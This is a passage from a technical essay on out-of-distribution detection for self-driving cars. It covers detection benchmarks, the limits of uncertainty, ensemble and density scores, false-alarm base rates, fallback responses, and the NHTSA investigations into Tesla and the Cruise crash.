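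Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. Suppose the anomalies in an image are a cow of 50,000 pixels and nine boxes of 500 pixels each. A detector that finds only the cow catches 92% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the ten objects. Object-level measures correct for this (definitions in Nandan, 2023). For each true object, sIoU is the area where the object and the predicted patches overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, leaving out pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring object. For each predicted patch, PPV is the share of its area that lies on a true object. F1* combines missed objects and false patches into one score.

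*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly, a strong detector from 2023, reached an F1* of 69.8% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle images. A car's planner may need more than a map of anomalous pixels. The benchmark page *Anomaly Instance Segmentation* notes that such a map doesn't separate one object from the next, which the car needs in order to track several of them.

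*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) also reviews this field with road obstacles as the practical application. This focus is sensible but leaves out much of what can go wrong. A detector could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still fail to flag the towed pickup in Phoenix, whose pixels any segmentation network should label "truck".

### Weather, attacks and ageing cameras

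Other tests measure whether a detector detects a change to the whole image. A unified driving benchmark from April 2026 compared nine common detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. Distance-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from familiar ones, and density-based detectors estimate how common such features are. Reconstruction-based detectors compress an image, rebuild it and treat a poor copy as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The fourth family uses generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

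The benchmark created its unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently, with density-based ones close behind. The other two families were less reliable, especially under attack. The results support starting with a distance-based detector for weather, but they don't show which family would detect a new class of object, such as a deer, because the benchmark contains none.

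Changes in the camera can also affect a detector, even when the road stays the same. A 2024 experiment tested state-of-the-art detectors on lens dirt, motion blur, bad weather and gradual sensor degradation, and found weaknesses in all of them. Altering even a single pixel, as an ageing sensor might, could noticeably change a detector's performance. A dead pixel may trigger alarms on every familiar scene, or it may shift the detector's scores so that a strange object no longer stands out.

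*DRIVE-C* (2026) allows more systematic testing of this by applying 12 kinds of camera corruption, each at five strengths, to driving footage from 10 scenarios. Developers can use the graded strengths to check whether a detector's score rises before the perception model starts to fail or only afterwards. The score can also rise too early, as in the fog experiment by Dario and colleagues, where flags multiplied long before errors did.

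### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing, a flaw that better formulas won't fix. Whether an input is out of distribution depends on where it came from. MSP and energy measure how strongly the network favours one of its known labels, and Mahalanobis measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. These quantities often correlate with whether an input is out of distribution, but the correlation isn't guaranteed.

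Detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty about the label can flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so more than one label is defensible and the network is rightly unsure. When Li and colleagues tried to tell these photographs apart from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures that uncertainty scores detected them little better than chance.

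MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% when tested on three sets of OOD images with 14 models trained or adapted to recognise the ImageNet classes. This means it accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images on average. The energy score and two similar scores also had average FPR95s above 60%.

Detectors that use a network's features can also fail, because training may teach the network only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. The researchers showed this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of its test images correctly. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, it had needed fur, legs and ears, but not the differences between cats and dogs that people easily see. When the researchers showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of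 0.537, barely better than chance.

The researchers split the errors of feature-based detectors into two parts by training an "oracle", a linear classifier fitted to labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features, which no real detector has. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to features that don't contain the difference between the two. For the largest DINOv2 model, which Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled web images, this part was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, measured as one minus the AUROC.

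Li and colleagues call that error irreducible for any detection method, which is slightly too strong. Their oracle is limited to a straight boundary through the feature space, and a curved boundary or features from earlier layers might separate some of the remaining images. But the gap between the oracle and the best real detector was also large, and this second part of the error is harder to dispute. It comes from features that are irrelevant to the difference and add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most relevant directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and wildlife, so a developer would need to know in advance which kinds of unfamiliar images to expect when choosing directions.

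#### Why ensembles may not help

A popular remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. The total uncertainty in their averaged prediction splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{average within each network}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

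Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one network. Disagreement should be high where the training data doesn't determine the answer. But disagreement measures doubt about which model is right, and adding more of the same kind of data removes that doubt everywhere, including for inputs far from the data.

The earlier truck classifier, which used only a vehicle's length, shows how. Its slope, 0.8 in that example, typically falls between about −0.2 and 1.8 when the classifier is fitted to different samples of 20 vehicles, half of them 4 metres long and half 6 metres. Those fits disagree about the 15-metre coach, giving probabilities of "truck" from 0.16 to almost 1. With samples of 20,000 vehicles, the slope stays between 0.77 and 0.83 and every fit gives a probability above 0.999, so the disagreement disappears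 even though the coach is as unfamiliar as before.

Li and colleagues observed the same effect in a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training set grew, accounting for uncertainty about the parameters improved detection less and less, until the results were close to those of a single model. However, they varied only the last, linear layer, and enough data determines a single best set of parameters for that layer. Whole networks are underspecified, so an ensemble of them may keep some useful disagreement even with a great deal of data. How much disagreement would remain with as much data as a driving fleet collects is an open question.

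#### Why density models also fail

Another approach is to replace the classifier with a model of how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flag the improbable ones. In the earlier example, with bell curves centred on 0 for training inputs and on 2 for OOD ones, even a perfect model of this kind isn't the best detector. Using the exact training density as the score ranks 3 and −3 as equally strange and gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as stranger and gets 0.92, the best possible AUROC here.

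Density also depends on details that have nothing to do with the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the pictures show dogs, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, although both are familiar. Density also changes with the scale used to express a measurement. If vehicles of 4 and 16 metres have the same density when a model uses length, the longer ones have four times the density when it uses the logarithm of length. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) develops this problem of changing coordinates.

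Experiments with real images confirm that a better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet photographs with one bell-shaped cluster per class, then deliberately made the clusters' shape less accurate in steps. Each step improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, that had trained only on ImageNet. It had never trained on textures but often reconstructed them accurately, so its reconstruction error was too low to identify them as out-of-distribution.

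### How much broader pretraining helps

Li and colleagues are right that none of these scores tests whether an input came from the training distribution. But the fourth premise requires only that the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well enough among those that cars encounter. Richer features help a lot with this, as their measurements show. The table gives the FPR95 of MSP (lower is better).

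| OOD images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Largest DINOv2 model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 56% |
| Textures | 66% | 48% |
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 70% | 45% |

A model trained on a wide range of images has learned more of the differences between things, including some that its current task doesn't need. But part of the gain in detection comes from earlier exposure to the test classes. Detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD classes come. Those classes were new to the final classifier but not to the features it uses. This exposure wouldn't help a model detect something nobody had photographed before, such as a new delivery robot.

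The best evidence from driving comes from *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025). The monitor passes each camera image through a broadly trained vision model, separate from the car's perception network, and compares the resulting features with those of the Cityscapes training images. The best version combined Grounding DINO, which can find objects from written descriptions, with a normalizing flow, a type of density model. The researchers compared it with several older detection scores, using real road hazards and objects that a generator had inserted into Cityscapes scenes.

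| Monitor | AUROC, real hazards | OOD images accepted, real hazards | OOD images accepted, inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50 | 97% | 97% |
| GradNorm, the best older score on real hazards | 0.80 | 43% | 94% |
| Flow on features learned from ImageNet | 0.86 | 44% | 53% |
| Flow on Grounding DINO features | 0.95 | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows use the same architecture and the same kind of density model, so the broader training probably accounts for most of the difference between them. The energy score did so badly partly because it was computed once for the whole street scene, and a small crate changes very little of the scene.

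These results also show that a density model can work if its features suit the problem, but Li and colleagues' objection still applies to choosing those features. Grounding DINO accepted 83% of the scenes with inserted objects when paired with a simpler measure, the average similarity to the training images. The largest DINOv2 model with a flow accepted 46% of the real hazards and 69% of the inserted objects. Keser and colleagues could identify the best combination because they had the OOD test images, which a developer preparing for unknown hazards would not have.

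The 0.95 may also overstate how well the monitor detects hazards, because the familiar test images came from Cityscapes and the hazards from Lost and Found, a separate collection recorded under similar conditions. A monitor that scores whole images could tell the two collections apart by their streets, much as Zech's networks identified the hospital without relying on signs of pneumonia. Testing the monitor on Lost and Found images without hazards would show how much of its score comes from the hazards.

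The monitor also detected some unfamiliar conditions much less reliably than others. Using the same threshold rule, it accepted 2% of real night scenes, 4% of snow scenes and 8% of fog scenes as familiar, but 35% of real rain scenes. It accepted almost none of the scenes with artificial rain, which imitates drops on the lens. A developer who had tested only with artificial rain would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor detects real rain.

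Finally, Keser and colleagues checked whether the score predicts errors. They tested a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India, then kept only the quarter of the images that the monitor scored as most familiar. The network's mean overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The score does identify riskier images, but discarding three-quarters of the dataset improved overlap by less than six percentage points.

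### Whether road hazards are an easier case

Telling dogs from cats is a hard test because they share so many features. A crate shares almost none with the asphalt it sits on, and detectors score correspondingly high on Lost & Found and the Obstacle Track. Li and colleagues' examples therefore overstate the difficulty of detecting this kind of hazard.

The reply covers only part of the problem, because roads also contain objects that closely resemble known classes, such as a person in a bulky costume or a trailer that looks like a parked car. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a review by Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), includes vehicles with large bullbars or unusual trailers among the objects a detector should flag. These will tend to produce features close to those of ordinary vehicles. This is often harmless, because it is correct to treat a car with a bullbar as a car.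 It is dangerous when an object strongly resembles a known class but requires different behaviour, as with the towed pickup.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the anomalies in the real-image benchmarks as things outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. That definition makes the test set easy to label, but it selects for objects that people find obviously different. High scores are therefore good evidence that a detector can find objects like crates and cows, but much weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar things that people would also overlook.

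### Independent signals

A detector that shares the perception network's features tends to share its blind spots. A second source of information can help if it fails on different inputs. Suppose a camera-based detector misses 20% of unfamiliar objects, and so does a detector that uses another sensor. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If the second one misses half of what the first one misses, the figure is 10%, and if they miss the same objects it stays at 20%. (The combination also inherits the false alarms of both, which matters once it has to run in traffic.)

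Lidar is the most obvious sensor to try for detecting unfamiliar objects because its laser pulses measure shape. A kangaroo standing in the lane registers as a solid obstacle even if the software was never trained to recognise one. According to the review of 3D applications, geometry can make detection more robust, and combining it with camera images can improve reliability. But familiar and unfamiliar objects can still be hard to tell apart, according to the same review, because an object can look very different from another angle and real lidar scans are sparse and incomplete. A distant tyre, for example, may return only a handful of points. Researchers have started to build tests for this, including a 3D anomaly dataset called Spotting the Unexpected, but there is less published evidence for lidar than for cameras.

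A detailed map could provide another check. If the map shows a straight, open lane where the perception system detects a wall, one of them is wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down either way. This argument is plausible but not well tested. The check would also miss errors that the map shares. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise the signs closing a freeway ramp, and a map that still showed the ramp as open would not have revealed the mistake.

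The evidence for vision-language models is better. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* aligned Mask2Anomaly's image features with the features of written descriptions. Average precision rose from 46.0% to 69.5% on the Lost & Found validation images and by 6.4 points on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images. The underlying detector stayed the same, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of what language adds. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP for the same purpose.

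Vision-language models are only partly independent of the perception network. They use the same camera image, so fog or a dirty lens affects both, and anything rare on the web is likely to be rare in their training data too. Lidar is more independent, but a vision-language model is better at identifying objects. Developers can use both, but they would have to measure how often both miss the same object, which can't be worked out from their separate scores.

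### What familiar data alone cannot determine

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), which extends work from 2022, proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn OOD detection, however much familiar data it has. Learning here means that, as an algorithm receives more familiar examples and no OOD ones, its error approaches the lowest that any detector of the permitted kind could achieve, whatever the familiar and OOD distributions are.

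Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, the OOD inputs are centred on either 2 or −2, and half of all inputs are OOD. The best detector for the first case flags everything above 1, and the best for the second flags everything below −1. Each misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. But the training data is identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart. Its best compromise is to flag everything beyond about 1.34 on either side, which gives an error of 21.7%. A billion more familiar examples would not reduce that figure, because none of them shows where the OOD inputs lie.

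So the impossibility theorems rule out a universal detector, which would train only on familiar inputs and come close to the best possible performance against every kind of unfamiliar input, but they allow for detectors that work well against particular kinds. Fang points out that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice and gives other conditions under which detection is learnable. The compromise above is also useful, since it gets 78% of inputs right without information about which case applies.

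The usual definition of learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds that several of the negative results become positive if that number may depend on the distribution.

A simple case shows how that relaxation can help. Suppose OOD inputs always lie at least some known distance from every familiar input. A detector can then flag any input that is at least that far from all its training examples. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate on familiar inputs shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. But no fixed number of examples brings that rate below a given level for every familiar distribution, because one with a long enough tail will keep producing inputs unlike any in the training set. With driving data, false alarms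 would persist longest on the rare but legitimate scenes that make up the tail.

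## When a warning makes the vehicle safer

A detector's flag affects safety only if the car acts on it, and every action has a downside. For example, a car that brakes for a harmless shadow may be hit from behind. The argument's fifth premise is that the system has a safer action available than relying on the model's output. Whether this is true therefore depends on how likely the flag is to be genuine and on what the car does next.

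### Comparing the two harms

Let $p$ be the probability that the car will cause harm if it carries on, given everything it has measured, including the flag. Let $H$ be the size of that harm, $r$ the share of it that an intervention would prevent, and $C$ the expected cost of intervening, which includes delay and any crash that the intervention itself causes. Intervening is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,H > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{rH}.$$

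The model handles many unfamiliar inputs correctly, so the probability $p$ is not the probability that the input is out of distribution (OOD). Hodge and colleagues repeat the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar to the robot but irrelevant to avoiding collisions, so the robot should continue as normal.

Suppose hitting a person counts as 1,000 units of harm, and let $p$ be the probability of that happening if the vehicle doesn't respond. Slowing down causes 0.1 units of harm and prevents half of the expected harm, while stopping in the lane causes 5 units and prevents 90% of it. Slowing is then worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000. Stopping prevents a further $400p$ units but causes 4.9 more, so it is better than slowing only when $p$ exceeds about 1 in 82. These numbers are invented, and a real company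 would have to defend its own. But for any reasonable values, a response that causes little harm can be justified on much weaker evidence than one that causes a lot.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of those frames while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. A million frames then contain:

- 100 OOD frames, of which the detector flags 95
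- 999,900 ordinary frames, of which it flags 49,995

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are correct, or about 1 in 530. At ten frames a second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, while an OOD frame appears about once every 17 minutes.

This detector would be excellent by the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores for familiar and OOD frames followed two bell curves of equal width. Most of its flags are false because ordinary frames are so common. In a sandstorm where half of all frames were OOD, 95% of its flags would be correct.

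If 1 in 20 genuine flags would end with the car hitting someone without a response, then $p$ is about 1 in 10,500 after a single flag, ignoring errors on familiar frames. Under the invented costs above, that is too low to justify even slowing down. For half of the flags to be genuine, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary frames while catching 95% of the OOD ones.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess, and the real rate must vary with the route and the weather.

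### Combining frames and grading the response

A car receives many frames of the same object, so it can wait for several flags before acting. In the example, the detector flags 95% of OOD frames and 5% of ordinary ones, so a flag is 19 times as likely on an OOD frame. If flags on successive frames were independent, three in a row would multiply the odds that the object is unfamiliar by $19^3$, or 6,859, raising the probability from 0.01% to about 41%. False alarms would then occur about every 14 minutes instead of every two seconds. The detector would catch 86% of unfamiliar objects in their first three frames. Waiting for the third frame would take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 6 metres.

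But successive frames are not independent. A strange billboard that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. Suppose that a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time, and a genuine flag by another 99% of the time. Three flags in a row are then genuine only about 1 time in 440, hardly better than the 1 in 530 for a single flag. Because the false alarms arrive in longer runs, there are fewer separate ones, about one every 20 seconds. Requiring three flags in a row only increases that interval to 25 seconds.

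If the frames were independent, three flags would raise $p$ to about 1 in 50, enough to justify stopping in the earlier example. Because the frames are correlated, $p$ is only about 1 in 8,700, which is too low to justify slowing down. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore make the car stop unnecessarily for objects such as billboards. Engineers can measure the correlation on recorded drives. A different viewing angle or another sensor should add more evidence than the next frame from the same camera.

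Waiting is less risky if the car responds in stages. After one flag, it can stop accelerating and leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. If the flags persist as the car gets closer, it can slow down, and if they don't clear, it can stop or ask for help. Too many false alarms are a problem even when the responses are mild. Hodge and colleagues warn that they make the system slow and lead its operators to distrust it. The detector also needs time to compute its score. Few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and fewer still consider the worst case.

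### Discarding doubtful pixels

Another response is to discard only the doubtful parts of the model's output. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, measured how much of the image a car would lose by doing this. They tested three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on images from four driving datasets.

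For each class, the researchers collected up to a million training pixels that the network had labelled correctly, and recorded the average and spread of the network's 19 class probabilities. They scored each new pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the average for its predicted class, and rejected pixels beyond a threshold. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. Risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, counting only the pixels that remain. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

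The table gives the coverage that remained once rejection had brought the risk down to 15%.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, German cities not used in training | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
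| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Rejecting one or two pixels in a hundred was enough on Cityscapes, but on the American images in BDD100K, even the best network would have had to reject more than 99% of pixels, leaving a car too little of the image to drive by. Still, rejecting half of the pixels could have cut that network's risk from about 43% to 29%.

The score was also worse at detecting errors on the datasets where errors were most common. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect pixels was 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes test images, but between 0.61 and 0.73 on the American ones. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because it removed correct pixels before incorrect ones.

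The researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which they call infeasible for a car in use, so a real system would probably do worse. But the results may also understate performance, because the datasets differ in camera position and labelling rules. For example, A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about labels.

When the system rejects its prediction for a pixel, the car may still be about to drive over the place that pixel shows. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk and that the vehicle should proceed with caution.

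### What needless braking has cost

From late 2021, many Tesla drivers complained that their cars braked for no visible reason while the driver-assistance system controlled the speed, a problem they called phantom braking. A false alarm from an OOD detector would make a car do the same thing, though the driver-assistance system was not itself such a detector.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 cars and counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low. Reports to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

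The record suggests that a brief slowdown has a small $C$, which supports slowing as a first response to a flag. But drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. NHTSA also noted that it closed the case without ruling out a safety defect.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this a degradation detection system.

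In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this stage, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents for review.

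In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA said that in each of those, the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning can be as useless as none. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 65 mph needs about 104 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The warning therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed. If it comes only one second before, the car hits at full speed while the driver is still reacting.

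Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

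Tesla says FSD handles most driving tasks but drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Tesla has also claimed that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how long the software takes to recognise a visibility problem once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system switches itself off. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise. The three intervals matter more to a driver than any AUROC because together they determine how long the driver has to react.

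Other NHTSA requests concern the balance between missed conditions and false alarms. The agency asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks for the thresholds and error counts for two versions of the warning software, and for any increase in missed conditions caused by reducing needless braking. A quieter alert would make sense if most alerts were false, but a driver looking away from the screen is less likely to notice it.

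NHTSA asks how many of the software's training images showed fog, glare or dust. This suggests that Tesla trained the software to recognise specific conditions rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Glare and fog are also among the most common conditions in driving, so the crashes are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. They are much stronger evidence that adding a detector does not make a car safe if it misses the condition or reacts too late.

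The letter also quotes a Tesla post, which says that because the company's global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA asks Tesla whether this is accurate. The mileage shows how much data the fleet could record, but however many miles other cars have driven, a car can't react safely to a vehicle that its cameras can no longer see because of glare.

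Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes and on false alarms. Digital Trends (2026) lists no recall from the investigation in an overview written after a crash on 13 October. NHTSA has not concluded that the system has a safety defect.

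### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is the least disruptive response to a warning and often the best first one, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a car recognises an obstacle only 25 metres away, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 mph it stops about 5 metres short of the obstacle, but at 40 mph it hits the obstacle at about 22 mph. If the car never recognises the obstacle, slowing down makes the collision less severe but doesn't prevent it.

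Stopping prevents the car from driving into something it has failed to recognise, but makes it an obstacle for everyone behind it. On a fast road, that can be more dangerous than carrying on slowly. In a city, a stopped car can block an ambulance, and a power cut might cause dozens of robotaxis to do so at once. Pulling over first is better for other traffic, but the car then has to find a clear path to the kerb using the same perception system that the warning suggests may be unreliable.

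Handing control to a driver works only if the driver is ready. People tend to become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, which researchers call automation complacency. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road, but it warns in its owner's manual that this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, as Digital Trends reports. In the October crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, but a sleeping driver would not have seen a visual alert.

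NHTSA's letter suggests that the drivers in the nine visibility crashes may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. They may therefore not have realised that they needed to act. If a system usually works in fog, its driver has little reason to expect it to fail the next time.

With remote assistance, a person can recognise a badly marked construction zone from a driverless car's cameras and suggest a way round it, provided the car can wait. The person cannot respond in time to an object half a second away, and a poor connection or a dirty lens limits what they see.

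The number of staff also limits how sensitive the detector can be. If 4,000 cars each made one false request every 14 minutes, the rate for three independent flags in a row, they would generate about 290 requests a minute. At one minute per request, about 290 people would be constantly busy with scenes that needed no help. A company can reduce the number of false requests by having the car ask for help only if the flag remains after the car has slowed down.

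### The Cruise crash of 2023

A fallback can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

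The car had already registered a collision, so it did not need a more sensitive alarm at that point. It based its response on a wrong description of what had happened. Pulling over is sensible after a sideswipe because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when the car has not located the person it hit. In the decision rule, $C$ should include that danger. A company that counts only the delay and discomfort a fallback causes will use the fallback too readily.

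Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put in more situations after a crash. It had estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, that would be once every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Like ordinary driving, fallbacks have a long tail of rare situations, and developers get less practice with fallbacks because cars use them less often.

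Staying still isn't always safe either, for example on a railway crossing. Hodge and colleagues describe research systems that choose a fallback to suit the scene. One of them, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans while a robot is moving, and accepts a plan only if it avoids known failure states. This check helps with failures that somebody has already listed, so the list would have had to include a pedestrian trapped under the car after a frontal impact.

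### Using flags to choose training data

A detector that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still help developers find useful recordings, because a false alarm takes up only some storage and perhaps a few seconds of a reviewer's time. In the base-rate example, 10,000 frames picked at random contain one OOD frame on average, while 10,000 flagged frames contain about 19. Developers who label flagged frames instead of random ones would therefore find about 19 times as many OOD frames for the same amount of labelling.

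After a drive, developers can review the flagged scenes, label the useful ones and add them to the next training set. Hodge and colleagues recommend first working out where each new scenario came from and whether it calls for some other measure. Developers may also have to revise the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety case, and they must retrain the detector along with the model.

A detector that flags 5% of ordinary frames saves 1,800 an hour from each camera, which is too many to handle in practice, and most are nearly identical. Keeping only one frame from each run of flagged frames and raising the threshold make the number manageable.

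A bigger problem is that the detector flags only scenes it scores as unusual. If it accepts an unfamiliar trailer because its features look like those of a parked car, the trailer never reaches a reviewer, and retraining on flagged scenes doesn't fill that gap in the training data. Developers can partly avoid this by also saving scenes in which sensors disagreed, a prediction failed or the car braked hard. They also need a random sample, because flagged scenes over-represent rare types, and a Good–Turing estimate based on them would badly overstate the probability of encountering a type not yet seen.

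Flags can also show where a car should not drive at all. Henriksson and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into parts and testing each one. Where developers can neither improve the model nor rely on a safety measure to catch its errors, they should remove that part from the ODD. For a network trained in Germany that would have to discard 99% of its pixels in America, removing America from the ODD is better than flagging every frame. It also avoids the base-rate problem, because the developers decide from thousands of images before the car is on the road.

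### What standards and regulators require

Several of the main standards and rules for automated driving require manufacturers to deal with the limits of what their systems can do. OOD detection is one way to meet that requirement, though none of the main standards or rules specifically requires it.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as when glare hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from those they find, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system after release. The standard lets them choose the technical methods.

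ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same kind of reasoning to components that use machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full ISO standard.) It covers the choice of training data, the safety requirements for the component and monitoring in use. OOD detection could be one of the monitoring measures, but a developer can argue for others. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

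United Nations regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. Such a system must have ways to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. UN Regulation 171, for systems that the driver must supervise, also sets requirements for the system's boundaries and for informing the driver. Under UN guidelines from 2024, fully automated systems should also recognise the limits of their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed for), and negotiators have been turning these guidelines into a binding regulation.

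These provisions all concern declared limits or loss of sensor range. A manufacturer can largely satisfy them with a rain sensor, satellite positioning and a check on camera visibility. The towed pickup truck in Phoenix was in clear view on a road within the ODD, so none of those checks would have flagged it.

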